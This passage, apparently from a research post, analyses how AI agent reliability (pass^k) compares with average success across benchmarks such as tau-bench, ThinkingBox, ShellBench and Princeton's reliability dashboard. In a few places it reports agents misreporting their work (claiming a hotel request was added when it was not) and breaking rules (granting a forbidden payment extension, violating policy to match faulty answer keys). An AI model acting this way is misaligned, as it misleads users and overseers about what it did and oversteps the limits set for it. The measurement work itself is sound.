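The nine-month figure is only an illustration, because it combines a ratio from an August 2025 estimate with a doubling time from newer tasks. The delay also depends on how fast horizons are growing. METR described the long-run trend as one doubling every six or seven months, and at that pace the same ratio gives a delay of 15 to 17 months. So a shorter delay may mean only that all horizons are growing faster.

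If reliability fell further behind, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon would grow. If that ratio doubled from 5.5 to 11 in a year when the 50% horizon grew tenfold, the 80% horizon would grow only fivefold, and the delay would lengthen by 3.6 months.

The ratio also depends on how METR fits the curve. METR (2026) tried reasonable alternatives, some of which doubled a recent model's 80% horizon. Doubling that horizon alone would halve the ratio and shorten the delay by 3.6 months. The version that best predicted results on held-out tasks gave every model the same slope. That suggests the differences in slope between models are mostly noise, but a shared slope also fixes the ratio, so the two horizons grow at the same rate by assumption.

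Even steady improvement can make the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons rise and fall if difficulty doesn't increase evenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models, so a small improvement can move a horizon through most of that range. The 50% horizon reaches the range first and lengthens quickly, and the 80% horizon does the same later. Comparisons made in between would show a growing but temporary lag.

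The delay also depends on how 80% success is defined. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses METR's data with a model that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If horizons keep growing exponentially, the model predicts that the 50% horizon will reach one month of work in September 2028. The 80% horizon gets there five months later for a task of average difficulty for its length, but 25 months later for a task picked at random, because the hardest tasks pull down the average success rate. Under the post's simplest version of accelerating growth, the 25-month delay shrinks to 14 months.

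A random task is the better guide for someone handing over work, and a statistician who works with METR agreed in the post's comments. But the length of the delay is very uncertain. The statistician's model gave recent systems 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, while the post's estimates were much shorter than METR's.

Growth rates are more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplied every human time by 2.3 would shift the date of an eight-hour 80% horizon by about four months. The 80% horizon would still trail the 50% horizon by the same amount of time, because both horizons would change by the same factor.

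### The lag built into pass^k

For pass^k, a lag can appear and then disappear even when only the agent's average success rate changes. If an agent has the same success rate on every task, raising that rate from 60% to 80% raises pass^8 from 2% to 17%, a gain of 15 points compared with 20 for the average. Raising the rate from 80% to 95% raises pass^8 from 17% to 66%, a gain of about 50 points compared with 15 for the average.

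At low success rates, pass^8 is close to zero and a small improvement barely raises it. A small rise in the success rate p raises pass^k by k × p^(k−1) times as much. One extra point of average success adds about 0.2 points to pass^8 at a 60% success rate and about 5.6 points at 95%.

The two gains are equal at a success rate of about 74%, where the gap between the scores peaks at 65 points. Above that rate, the gap shrinks. The peak is at 63% with k = 4 and at 85% with k = 20. Two researchers could therefore test the same series of models and disagree about whether the gap was widening, just because one chose a larger k.

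Reliability can also lag average success by many months. When all tasks have the same success rate, pass^8 doesn't reach 80% until average success is about 97%. Agent D from the previous section, whose success rate is the same for all tasks of a given length, reaches a pass^8 of 80% only on tasks of about three and a half minutes. It already averages 80% on half-hour tasks, but if its horizons doubled every 3.6 months, it would need about 11 more months to reach a pass^8 of 80% on them. Agent C would have no delay because its results never vary between runs.

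The arithmetic of repeated runs can make agents look either more or less consistent. *The "I Don't Know" Filter* (2026) compares its results on function calling, in which a model has to choose the right tool and inputs, with those from the original τ-bench. Pass^k for some of the 2024 models had dropped by almost half by the fourth run, while the newer models typically lost only about 10% by the fifth. The paper suggests that models have become more consistent, which may be true, but an agent with a 97% chance of success on every task would also lose about 11% by the fifth run. To show a separate gain in consistency, the comparison would have to subtract the effect of higher average success.

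### A fair comparison

To test whether reliability has fallen behind, one can compare the measured pass^k with what it would have been if the agent had improved equally on every task. Equal improvement can be defined as multiplying the odds of success on every task by the same number, which adds the same amount to each task's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). Adding the same number of percentage points to each success rate would not work, because a task at 96% has only four points left to gain.

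*CWE-bench* (2026) fits the Rasch model, a standard tool for analysing exams, to AI agents that attempted each of 250 computer security tasks four times. The model gives each agent one number for ability and each task one for difficulty, and the log-odds of success are the ability minus the difficulty. Replacing an agent with a more able one therefore raises the log-odds by the same amount on every task.

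Suppose an old agent has success rates of 96%, 80%, 50%, 20% and 4% on five tasks. If a successor improves equally on all five, multiplying the odds of success by four, the 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 94% (16 to 1) and the 50% (1 to 1) becomes 80% (4 to 1). The last column shows another possible successor, agent E, with the same average success rate.

| | Old agent | Equal improvement | Agent E |
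|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 96% | 99% | 96% |
| Task 2 | 80% | 94% | 90% |
| Task 3 | 50% | 80% | 82% |
| Task 4 | 20% | 50% | 52% |
| Task 5 | 4% | 14% | 17% |
| Average success | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| pass^8 | 18% | 34% | 27% |

With equal improvement, pass^8 rises from 18% to 34%. The gap between pass^8 and average success widens slightly, from 32 points to 33, but the wider gap isn't a separate reliability problem.

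Agent E's pass^8 is seven points lower than its average success rate would lead us to expect. It still fails the easiest task as often as the old agent did, and it reaches its average by improving on harder tasks, where a higher success rate adds little to pass^8. Only a shortfall of this kind is evidence that reliability has lagged average success.

With real agents, a researcher would estimate the old agent's success rate on each task and find the single increase in log-odds that, applied to every task, raises its average to the new agent's. The researcher would then calculate the pass^k that this increase would produce and compare it with the new agent's actual pass^k. Headline scores aren't enough for this comparison because they don't show how an agent's successes are spread across tasks. The two agents that *Bank-World* tested had pass^2 scores of 24% and 33%, but their pass^8 scores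 were 0% and 24%, because only one of them had any tasks it solved every time.

METR's curve also can't replace results on each task. According to Nguyen and Fithian, if task length alone determined an agent's chance of success, about 60% of its sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but the actual figure was 83%. A pass^k calculated from the curve would therefore usually be too low.

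Odds are also hard to estimate from a small number of runs. If an agent succeeds in eight runs out of eight, its estimated odds of success are infinite, and multiplying them changes nothing, even though the agent may still have room to improve. A statistical model can fill in plausible success rates by assuming how difficulty varies across tasks, but *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) repeats a warning from Jiang and colleagues that even 30 test takers are too few to estimate the properties of individual tasks well. They recommend simulating results from the fitted model and checking whether the method recovers the values used in the simulation.

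Researchers also disagree about whether equal steps in log-odds are equal improvements. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) cites some who treat log-odds as a meaningful scale and others who think it merely convenient, since stretching the ability scale unevenly would give an equally valid model. Lewis adds that the Rasch model assumes every question separates strong from weak models equally sharply, but real questions vary in how sharply they do this.

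Log-odds still seem a reasonable starting point. In Nguyen and Fithian's tests on held-out tasks, a model in which the difference between any two AIs' log-odds of success was the same at every task length beat METR's model, which fits a separate slope for each AI, on 11 of 12 measures. But this result doesn't support assuming the same difference on every individual task. The fit is also doubtful for very easy tasks, which matter most to pass^k, because METR found that AIs occasionally fail tasks the curve predicts they will almost certainly complete. Faulty tasks can also cause such failures, so a researcher who found more failures than predicted would need to read the failed runs before attributing them to the agent.

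### When the cause matters

The reason reliability lags average success arguably doesn't matter to the person using the agent. An airline customer who wrongly pays for a bag loses the same money whether the agent has a special weakness or the chance of succeeding every time simply falls as attempts increase.

Decisions about an agent as it is now, such as whether it can change bookings without a check and how many clerks should review its work, depend on how often it fails and how much harm the failures do. If a task needs a 98% success rate to be worth automating, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time isn't good enough, whatever the reason for its failures.

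The cause of low reliability affects whether the airline should wait for a better model. Suppose its agent succeeds 80% of the time on every kind of request, so its pass^8 is 17%. If the next model improves equally on all of them and reaches 95%, pass^8 will rise to 66%, so the airline might hire temporary reviewers and wait. But if the agent makes a mistake in 4% of simple bookings, and new models keep doing so, pass^8 on those bookings will stay at 72% however much better the models get at difficult ones. The airline would then do better to make the booking software enforce the baggage rule than to wait.

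AI developers face a similar choice. If pass^k is rising as equal improvement predicts, work that makes models generally more capable will raise it too. A persistent shortfall would justify separate work on the errors agents still make on easy tasks.

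## Repeated-trial scores from one model generation to the next

To show a trend in pass^k, researchers need scores from several generations of models, each run several times on the same tasks with the same simulated customer and harness. Few published scores meet these conditions. The τ-bench family has the longest record of pass^k scores, but the test has been revised twice, so the scores don't form one continuous series.

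### The original τ-bench

Yao and colleagues list scores for several 2024 models on the original 50 airline tasks. The four models below used the same kind of harness, in which the model calls the tools directly.

| Model | First released | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 42.0% | 27.3% | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 36.0% | 22.4% | 16.9% | 13.9% |
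| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 22.5% | 14.0% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | October 2024 | 46.0% | 32.6% | 26.3% | 22.5% |

GPT-4o mini is a smaller, cheaper model and not a successor to GPT-4o, so the only comparison between generations is between the June and October versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Average success rose by 10 points and pass^4 by 8.6, so the gap widened slightly, from 22.1 points to 23.5. In percentage terms, pass^4 grew faster, by 62% compared with 28% for average success. Pass^4 also reaches a given score later than average success does, since the October model's pass^4 is still well below the June model's average.

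If the update had improved the odds of success equally on every task, pass^4 would have risen to roughly 20%. The actual figure is a little higher, so there is no sign of a separate reliability problem. But this is weak evidence, because the 8.6-point rise amounts to about four tasks on a 50-task test.

A change of harness can matter as much as a new model. When GPT-4o wrote its actions as text instead of calling the tools directly, its average fell from 42.0% to 36.5%. When it also wrote out its reasoning before each action, its average fell further to 32.5%, but its pass^4 rose from 14.0% to 16.0%. The original paper reported an average of about 35% for GPT-4o on these tasks.

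### Why scores from different versions don't join up

The 2025 version, τ²-bench, added 114 telecom tasks. In these tasks, both the agent and the simulated customer can use tools, as in real technical support (*MUA-RL*, 2025). The agent therefore has to guide the customer as well as act correctly itself.

τ³-bench followed in March 2026. Sierra's *tau3-bench* page counts 375 tasks in four domains, including a new banking domain where the agent has to search a collection of documents for the rules and for some of its tools. The project that Yao and colleagues began also lists more than 75 task fixes in this version. An average over all of τ³-bench is thus an average over different work from τ²-bench's.

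The model playing the simulated customer also changed. It was GPT-4 in the original test, GPT-4.1 in the τ²-bench conversations that Barres and colleagues checked for errors, and GPT-5.2 in the conversations behind some recent scores.

Mixing versions can distort a comparison considerably. Codesota, a site that collects test results, lists GLM-5 at 89.7% on τ²-bench. A result credited to Sierra's leaderboard, with GPT-5.2 simulating the customer, puts the same model at 63.2%. A chart that joined the two would show a fall of 26.5 points. Both figures are averages, and developers often publish results from only one run per task, which isn't enough to calculate pass^k.

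Leaked test tasks can also make a series of scores unreliable. In December 2025, Princeton HAL removed all results for one harness from its *TAU-bench Airline* page because the harness's built-in examples included tasks from the test. Sierra now lets readers of its leaderboard open the conversations behind a score, which should make such problems easier to find.

### How faulty tasks cap the score

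The 24 faulty airline tasks on Princeton's list have either wrong answer keys or ambiguous descriptions, and how much they limit pass^k depends on the mix of the two. The table gives the highest scores a flawless, rule-following agent could get under three hypothetical mixes, assuming it fails every run of tasks with wrong keys and passes half its runs of ambiguous ones.

| Faults in the 24 tasks | Highest average success | Highest pass^4 |
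|---|---|---|
| All have wrong answer keys | 52% | 52% |
| 12 wrong keys, 12 ambiguous | 64% | 53.5% |
| All ambiguous | 76% | 55% |

If all the faulty tasks were ambiguous, better models could raise average success as high as 76%, but pass^4 would stop at 55%. Flaws in the test would then make reliability appear to stall while average success kept rising. Three ambiguous tasks out of 50 would limit a flawless agent's pass^8 to 94%.

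Some agents can score above the caps. If the answer key requires a cancellation that the policy forbids, an agent passes by breaking the policy. Fixing the tasks may therefore lower some models' scores and raise others'.

Removing the faulty tasks leaves only 26, so each accounts for nearly four percentage points of pass^k. Repairing them, as in τ³-bench, keeps the test larger, but the new scores can't be compared with older models' scores unless someone reruns those models.

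### In-car assistants

CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants, has a longer series of scores than the τ-bench airline table. Its organisers ran models from several generations themselves and published average success and pass^3.

| Model | Average success | pass^3 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 54% | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 68% | 53% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% | 47% | 12 |
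| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65% | 52% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | 58% | 9 |

Pass^3 moved in opposite directions in the two developers' latest model updates. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, average success rose by three points but pass^3 fell by one, which would count as a real lag in consistency. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, average success rose by two points and pass^3 by six.

The gain for Opus 4.6 came mostly from ordinary requests, where pass^3 rose from 67% to 80%. On tasks where the assistant must recognise that it lacks a tool or some information, pass^3 fell from 52% to 48%. These are small differences on one test, and either developer's result could be partly due to chance.

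### ThinkingBox

ThinkingBox, a test built at Microsoft, has more tasks and many more runs. Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each of its 507 tasks, which cover retail, hotel bookings, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. GPT-5.4-mini plays the customer or employee. The opening message is the same on every run, but later replies vary, and the agent has to ask for some of the facts it needs.

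Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives an example of a failure that ThinkingBox is meant to catch. A traveller asks for a quiet room, and the agent replies that it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty. The grader fails this run because it compares the records the agent leaves behind with the correct ones. It also checks the agent's final message in 30 of the 507 tasks, so in the other 477 an agent that does the work correctly but describes it wrongly still passes.

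Failed runs often look successful. In one, a car-insurance customer asked for a payment extension. The agent looked up the account and saw that the customer had already received two in the past 12 months, the most the rules allowed, but granted a third. No tool returned an error. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs from 12 models and found that in 81% the agent had changed at least one record and ended the conversation normally. A company that looked only for error messages or unfinished conversations would miss most of these failures.

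#### Results by generation

Most of the published pass^20 scores are too high because Li and colleagues raise each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, which overstates pass^k. They chose this method because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than 20 successes and so separates weak models poorly. Using the share of tasks a model solved on all 20 runs avoids the bias and lowers Kimi-K3's score from 17.6% to 13.4% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 10.9% to 7.5%.

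| Model | Average success | Solved on all 20 runs | Solved on none | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 8.7% | 15.2% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 8.9% | 65.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 16.2% | 13.2% | 70.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% | 29.0% | 25.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 20.9% | 31.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.7% | 3.2% | 15.8% | 81.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% | 6.1% | 80.5% |
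| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.9% | 2.4% | 21.5% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 81.9% |

GPT-6 Astra's average is seven points lower than GPT-5.4's, but its results were more consistent. There were nearly twice as many tasks that it solved on every run, and over three times as many that it failed on every run. It had mixed results on only a quarter of the tasks, compared with two-thirds for GPT-5.4. GPT-6 Astra may still be more useful to a company that can find out in advance which requests the agent handles.

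It's unclear why GPT-6 Astra is so consistent. A side experiment suggests the reason isn't that it produces nearly the same text each time. On 164 short programming problems, with five attempts at each, it solved 94.8% on average and 94.5% all five times, but its five programs were identical on no more than 16 problems. This result may not carry over to customer service.

Three of the generation changes in the table allow a rough test of whether improvement was equal across tasks. The calculation approximates the older model's success rates across tasks with a smooth curve (a beta distribution) that matches its average and its share of tasks solved on all 20 runs, then raises the odds of success equally on every task.

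| Older and newer model | Solved on all 20 runs, older | Expected for newer | Actual for newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 8.7% | about 20% | 25.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 and Kimi-K3 | 3.2% | about 10% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B | 2.4% | about 8% | 7.5% |

None of the three newer models fell clearly short of its expected figure, and two exceeded theirs. The gap between average success and the share solved on all 20 runs widened in every pair, but equal improvement would have widened it too. The expected figures depend on the assumed curve, especially for the easiest tasks, so a difference of a few points means little. The step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 is harder to interpret, because Li and colleagues couldn't confirm the settings of the Claude models in the programming experiment, where Opus 4.6 gave unusually repetitive answers.

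Errors by the simulated customer may have lowered some models' scores more than others'. Two AI judges checked 19,390 of the customer's messages for contradictions and for important claims that its script and the conversation didn't support. They flagged 6.3%, though human reviewers agreed with only about half of a sample of these flags. The judges flagged 1.7% of messages in conversations with Claude Opus 5, 10.4% with GPT-5.4 and 23.9% with GPT-5.2. Customer errors could therefore explain some of GPT-5.2's inconsistency, which would make GPT-5.4's improvement look larger than it was. If such errors ruined even 1% of runs at random, a flawless agent would solve only 82% of tasks on all 20 runs.

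#### The cost of dependable runs

Li and colleagues also estimated the cost of dependable results by dividing the total cost of a model's runs, including failures, by the number of tasks the model solved on all 20 runs.

| Model | Cost per successful run | Cost per task solved on all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | $0.13 | $9.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.13 | $6.80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.29 | $7.45 |
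| Claude Opus 5 | $0.48 | $13.30 |

GPT-6 Astra ranks eighth of the 18 models by cost per successful run but second by cost per task solved every time. A buyer who compared models only by average success and price would probably overlook it.

The last column shows the cost of finding dependable tasks by running every task 20 times. It is not an estimate of the cost of doing one job reliably, and it leaves out the damage from failed runs, such as a refund to the wrong customer. An agent that succeeds in all 20 runs of a task can still fail the next one, because an agent that gets a task right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of passing all 20.

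#### Training on the test's reward

ThinkingBox can also train models by rewarding a run only if it passes every check. Li and colleagues trained models this way on tasks outside the 507. Training all of Qwen3.8-27B's weights raised its average success from 51.7% to 60.8%, above GPT-6 Astra's. Training only a small add-on to Qwen3.6-27B raised its average from 32.9% to 53.2%.

These results are averages, so they don't show that the trained models became more consistent. The choice of training tasks gives some reason for doubt. Li and colleagues left out tasks that the untrained model seemed to solve at least 90% of the time, because a model learns little from tasks it nearly always passes. But increasing the success rate on one such task from 90% to 99% raises the chance of 20 straight successes from 12% to 82%. Training on harder tasks may still help with easy ones, and running the trained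 models 20 times on each task would show whether it does.

### ShellBench

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested agents on everyday personal tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or checking a bill. They based the 100 tasks on patterns in more than 10 million requests to AI assistants. Most tasks come with a folder of files, typically around 190, some of them outdated or contradictory. To pass a task, the agent has to meet every correctness and safety requirement.

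A November preprint reported 53,100 runs of 12 models. The December version covers 84,600 runs of 19 models, using five harnesses and three reasoning-effort settings. Each combination of model, harness and effort setting was run three times on every task.

Across all combinations, 42.9% of runs passed. At least one of the three runs passed in 59.9% of cases, and all three passed in 26.5%. GPT-6 Astra had the best average, 62.5%, and passed all three runs in 48.8% of cases. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have passed all three in about 24% of cases, so here too it must solve some tasks far more reliably than others.

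Some runs fail even though the agent gets the main answer right. In one task, the agent has to recommend a restaurant that suits a group's budget, diets and schedule, and name the files that support the choice. The agents picked the right restaurant in 828 of 846 runs but passed only 220. In 518 runs, their only failure was not naming all the required files. A user who just wanted a place to eat would count far more of these runs as successes.

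The grader adds some inconsistency. GPT-6.1 Sol grades 90 of the 100 tasks, and when people checked a sample of its decisions, they agreed with 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. A typical task has seven or eight requirements, so occasional errors add up. On a task with eight requirements, if the grader wrongly failed a met requirement 1% of the time, a flawless agent would pass about 92% of runs and would pass all three runs about 79% of the time. Koc and colleagues also note that their published data don't separate retries from other runs. Rerunning a failed attempt and keeping the success would inflate the consistency score.

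ShellBench also shows how much a comparison between generations depends on settings. Averaged over the three effort levels, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 58.8%, almost four points below GPT-6 Astra, but at the highest effort it led by 66.4% to 64.3%. Among the five best models, changing the harness typically moved a model's score by 9.6 points, more than the typical spread of 7.9 points between models in the same harness. A series that took each new model's score from a different harness could easily show a rise or fall that had nothing to do with the models.

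### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released a test of very easy questions on November 24, 2026. It tests models on single questions, not agents that take many steps with tools, so its results are weak evidence of how well agents handle bookings or refunds. But it measures errors on easy tasks, which matter most for pass^k.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions, using text and images, that people find simple. For example, a model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, or give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four closely related versions. Under the strict score, a model must succeed consistently across a family and over repeated runs.

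The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on average. Their strict scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

Much of this drop comes from requiring all four answers in a family to be right. A model with an independent 97% chance on every question would meet that requirement about 89% of the time, even with one attempt at each. Kelly and colleagues' main measure, the "Family Reliability Gap", makes the drop look larger because it starts from the chance of at least one success in a family, which is 100% for the top five models. The gap ranges from 7.6 points for the best model to 80.1 for the worst.

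The failures are real, though, and visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text and symbols, so a model might improve a great deal at mathematics and programming without becoming more reliable at reading a sign. The best model falls short on only about ten families, so a few faulty questions could also account for a good part of its shortfall.

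### How long and clean the series are

None of these series is long and clean enough to measure how fast pass^k is growing, or how many months it trails average success. The τ-bench airline scores cover five months of releases, and many of the test's tasks are faulty. CAR-bench covers about ten months, but its latest models' scores differ by only a few points. ThinkingBox is the cleanest, because one team ran every model on the same tasks with the same simulated customer, but it covers only one or two generational steps for most developers.

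Small differences also take many runs to detect. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a two-point gain in average success takes about nine runs per task, and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36. Their coding test had 500 tasks, so a smaller test would need more runs per task.

Existing records might provide better evidence. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench* page has results on individual τ²-bench items for 31 models or agents, which are needed to compare actual pass^k with the pass^k that equal improvement would produce. The page marks the test as saturated, so the best averages have little room left to rise. Pass^k may still have room, but any faulty tasks would account for much of it.

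The longest comparison, on Princeton HAL's *Key Findings* page, covers 24 months of models, but its overall reliability score includes more than success on repeated runs.

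## Princeton's measurements of consistency apart from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues found small reliability gains when they tried to measure reliability separately from average success, which they call accuracy. Their 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between March 2024 and May 2026. The scores are on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* dashboard.

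### Two tests and twelve metrics

One test is the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known faults. The other is GAIA, a set of 165 questions. People usually get these questions right, but an agent may need to search the web, open files or run code to answer them. Each question has a short answer that the agent has to match.

Rabanser and colleagues report running each task five times. They set the temperature to zero where a model allowed it. This removes the random choice of words but not the effects of rounding. They acknowledge that agents may be less consistent at the settings that give the best accuracy. They also ran the tasks with reworded instructions, with reformatted data, and with tools that sometimes failed. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its result from 0 to 100.

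| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs agree in success or failure |
| | Trajectory (mix) | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Trajectory (order) | Whether runs take actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How steady cost, time and tool use are |
| Robustness | Faults | Share of normal accuracy kept when tools fail |
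| | Environment | Share kept when data formats change |
| | Prompts | Share kept when instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | How close stated confidence is to each result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
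| | Harm | How mild the violations are |

Every score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Predictability is the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). The overall score excludes safety because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1%.

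Consistency makes up a third of the overall score and gives equal weight to outcomes, trajectories and resources. Outcome consistency, the metric closest to pass^k, therefore makes up only a ninth of the overall score.

### Trends in the overall score

These are the dashboard's scores for seven of the 15 models, averaged over both tests.

| Model | Released | Accuracy | Reliability | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
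|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 62.2% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 46.7% | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 79.1% | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
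| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

Reliability started much closer to its maximum than accuracy did, so it is fairer to compare how much of the remaining distance each has covered. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy covered 46% of the distance to 100%, and reliability 33% of the distance to 1. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, the figures are 45% and 20%, and from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, they are 58% and 44%. By this measure, reliability still rose more slowly than accuracy, but the gap is smaller than in the raw scores.

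Rabanser and colleagues report moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely any on GAIA, perhaps because open-ended questions leave more ways to fail. The contrast is weaker for these three pairs of models, whose reliability rose by 0.05 to 0.14 on the airline tasks and by 0.04 to 0.10 on GAIA. According to the dashboard's commentary, GPT-5.5 is no more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor. But GPT-5.5 scores 0.79 on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and GPT-5.2 scores 0.72, so the commentary's comparison may be with a version of GPT-5.2 that reasons for longer.

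Robustness scores had little room to rise. A weak agent can score well by doing no worse than usual, and Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.98 on the airline tasks even though it failed about four runs in five. The fault test was also mild. The software made a fifth of tool calls fail, but according to the published pseudocode, it retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third, so only about 2% of calls would have ended in a lasting error.

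Accuracy fell more when instructions were reworded to imitate real users, with typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences. On GAIA, GPT-5.2 kept 73% of its normal accuracy and GPT-5.5 kept 91%. The two newer Gemini models also did better than their predecessors on both tests, so this part of reliability has improved.

Safety improved too, as judged by GPT-4o. Claude 3 Haiku broke no rules on 36% of airline tasks, compared with 95% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for GPT-5.5. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

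### Why outcome consistency can fall as agents improve

If p is an agent's success rate on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

and the overall figure is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the runs always agree and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Agent A, whose results never vary, scores 1. Agent B, with its 60% chance on every task, scores 0.04. Subtracting the score from 1 and halving the result gives the chance that two runs of a task end differently.

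An agent that fails every run of every task also has an outcome consistency of 1. If it starts to solve some tasks some of the time, its outcome consistency has to fall, and recovers only when most of its success rates are well above 50%. The middle column below shows the old agent from the earlier example of equal improvement. On every task, the weak agent has one-sixteenth of the old agent's odds of success, and the strong agent has 16 times the old agent's odds.

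| | Weak agent | Middle agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates on five tasks | 60%, 20%, 6%, 2%, 0.3% | 96%, 80%, 50%, 20%, 4% | 99.7%, 98%, 94%, 80%, 40% |
| Average success | 18% | 50% | 82% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| pass^8 | 0.3% | 18% | 53% |

The strong agent is far more useful than the weak one, but they have the same outcome consistency. The dashboard's scores follow a similar pattern, with outcome consistency of 0.80 for the agent with 16.7% accuracy, 0.55 for one with 50.3%, and between 0.81 and 0.87 for the four with accuracy of about 75% to 80%.

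Claude 3 Haiku succeeded as often as GPT-5.5 failed, which makes the two models useful for testing consistency apart from accuracy. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.76. Its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 79.5% and 0.83. These figures fit three runs of each task, not the five in the paper, with Claude 3 Haiku succeeding in 16 of its 78 runs and GPT-5.5 failing in 16 of its 78.

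If the tasks' difficulties were spread evenly around the middle, equal improvement would have left outcome consistency at 0.76. GPT-5.5 did slightly better, with mixed results on five tasks compared with seven for Claude 3 Haiku. It solved at least 18 tasks on all three runs, while Claude 3 Haiku solved at most three. That improvement barely changes outcome consistency, though a company would notice it immediately.

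The same reasoning applies to successive models from one developer. The table below assumes that task difficulties follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale and that the newer model has improved equally on every task. The older scores come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *Benchmark* (for GAIA) and *Provider* (for Google).

| Older and newer model | Test | Older | Expected for newer | Actual for newer |
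|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 | Airline | 0.80 | about 0.85 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 0.58 | about 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro | Airline | 0.66 | about 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 0.73 | about 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash | Airline | 0.73 | about 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 0.73 | about 0.80 | 0.84 |

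The newer model matched or beat its expected score in five of the six comparisons. The exception was GPT-5.5 on the airline tasks, which fell short by less than the effect of a single task with mixed results. GPT-5.5's slow progress on GAIA is also about what would be expected from the arithmetic, because its accuracy rose from 33% to 63%, across the middle of the range, where outcome consistency is lowest.

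This explains the flat stretches in outcome consistency but little of the plateau in overall reliability. Even with perfect outcome consistency, GPT-5.5's overall score would rise only from 0.84 to 0.87.

### A corrected formula and the effect of few runs

The preprint used a formula that gave zero to any task with mixed results, so an agent that solved a task four times out of five scored no better on it than one that solved it twice. The metric therefore measured the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. Four readers spotted the mistake, and the final version uses the formula above.

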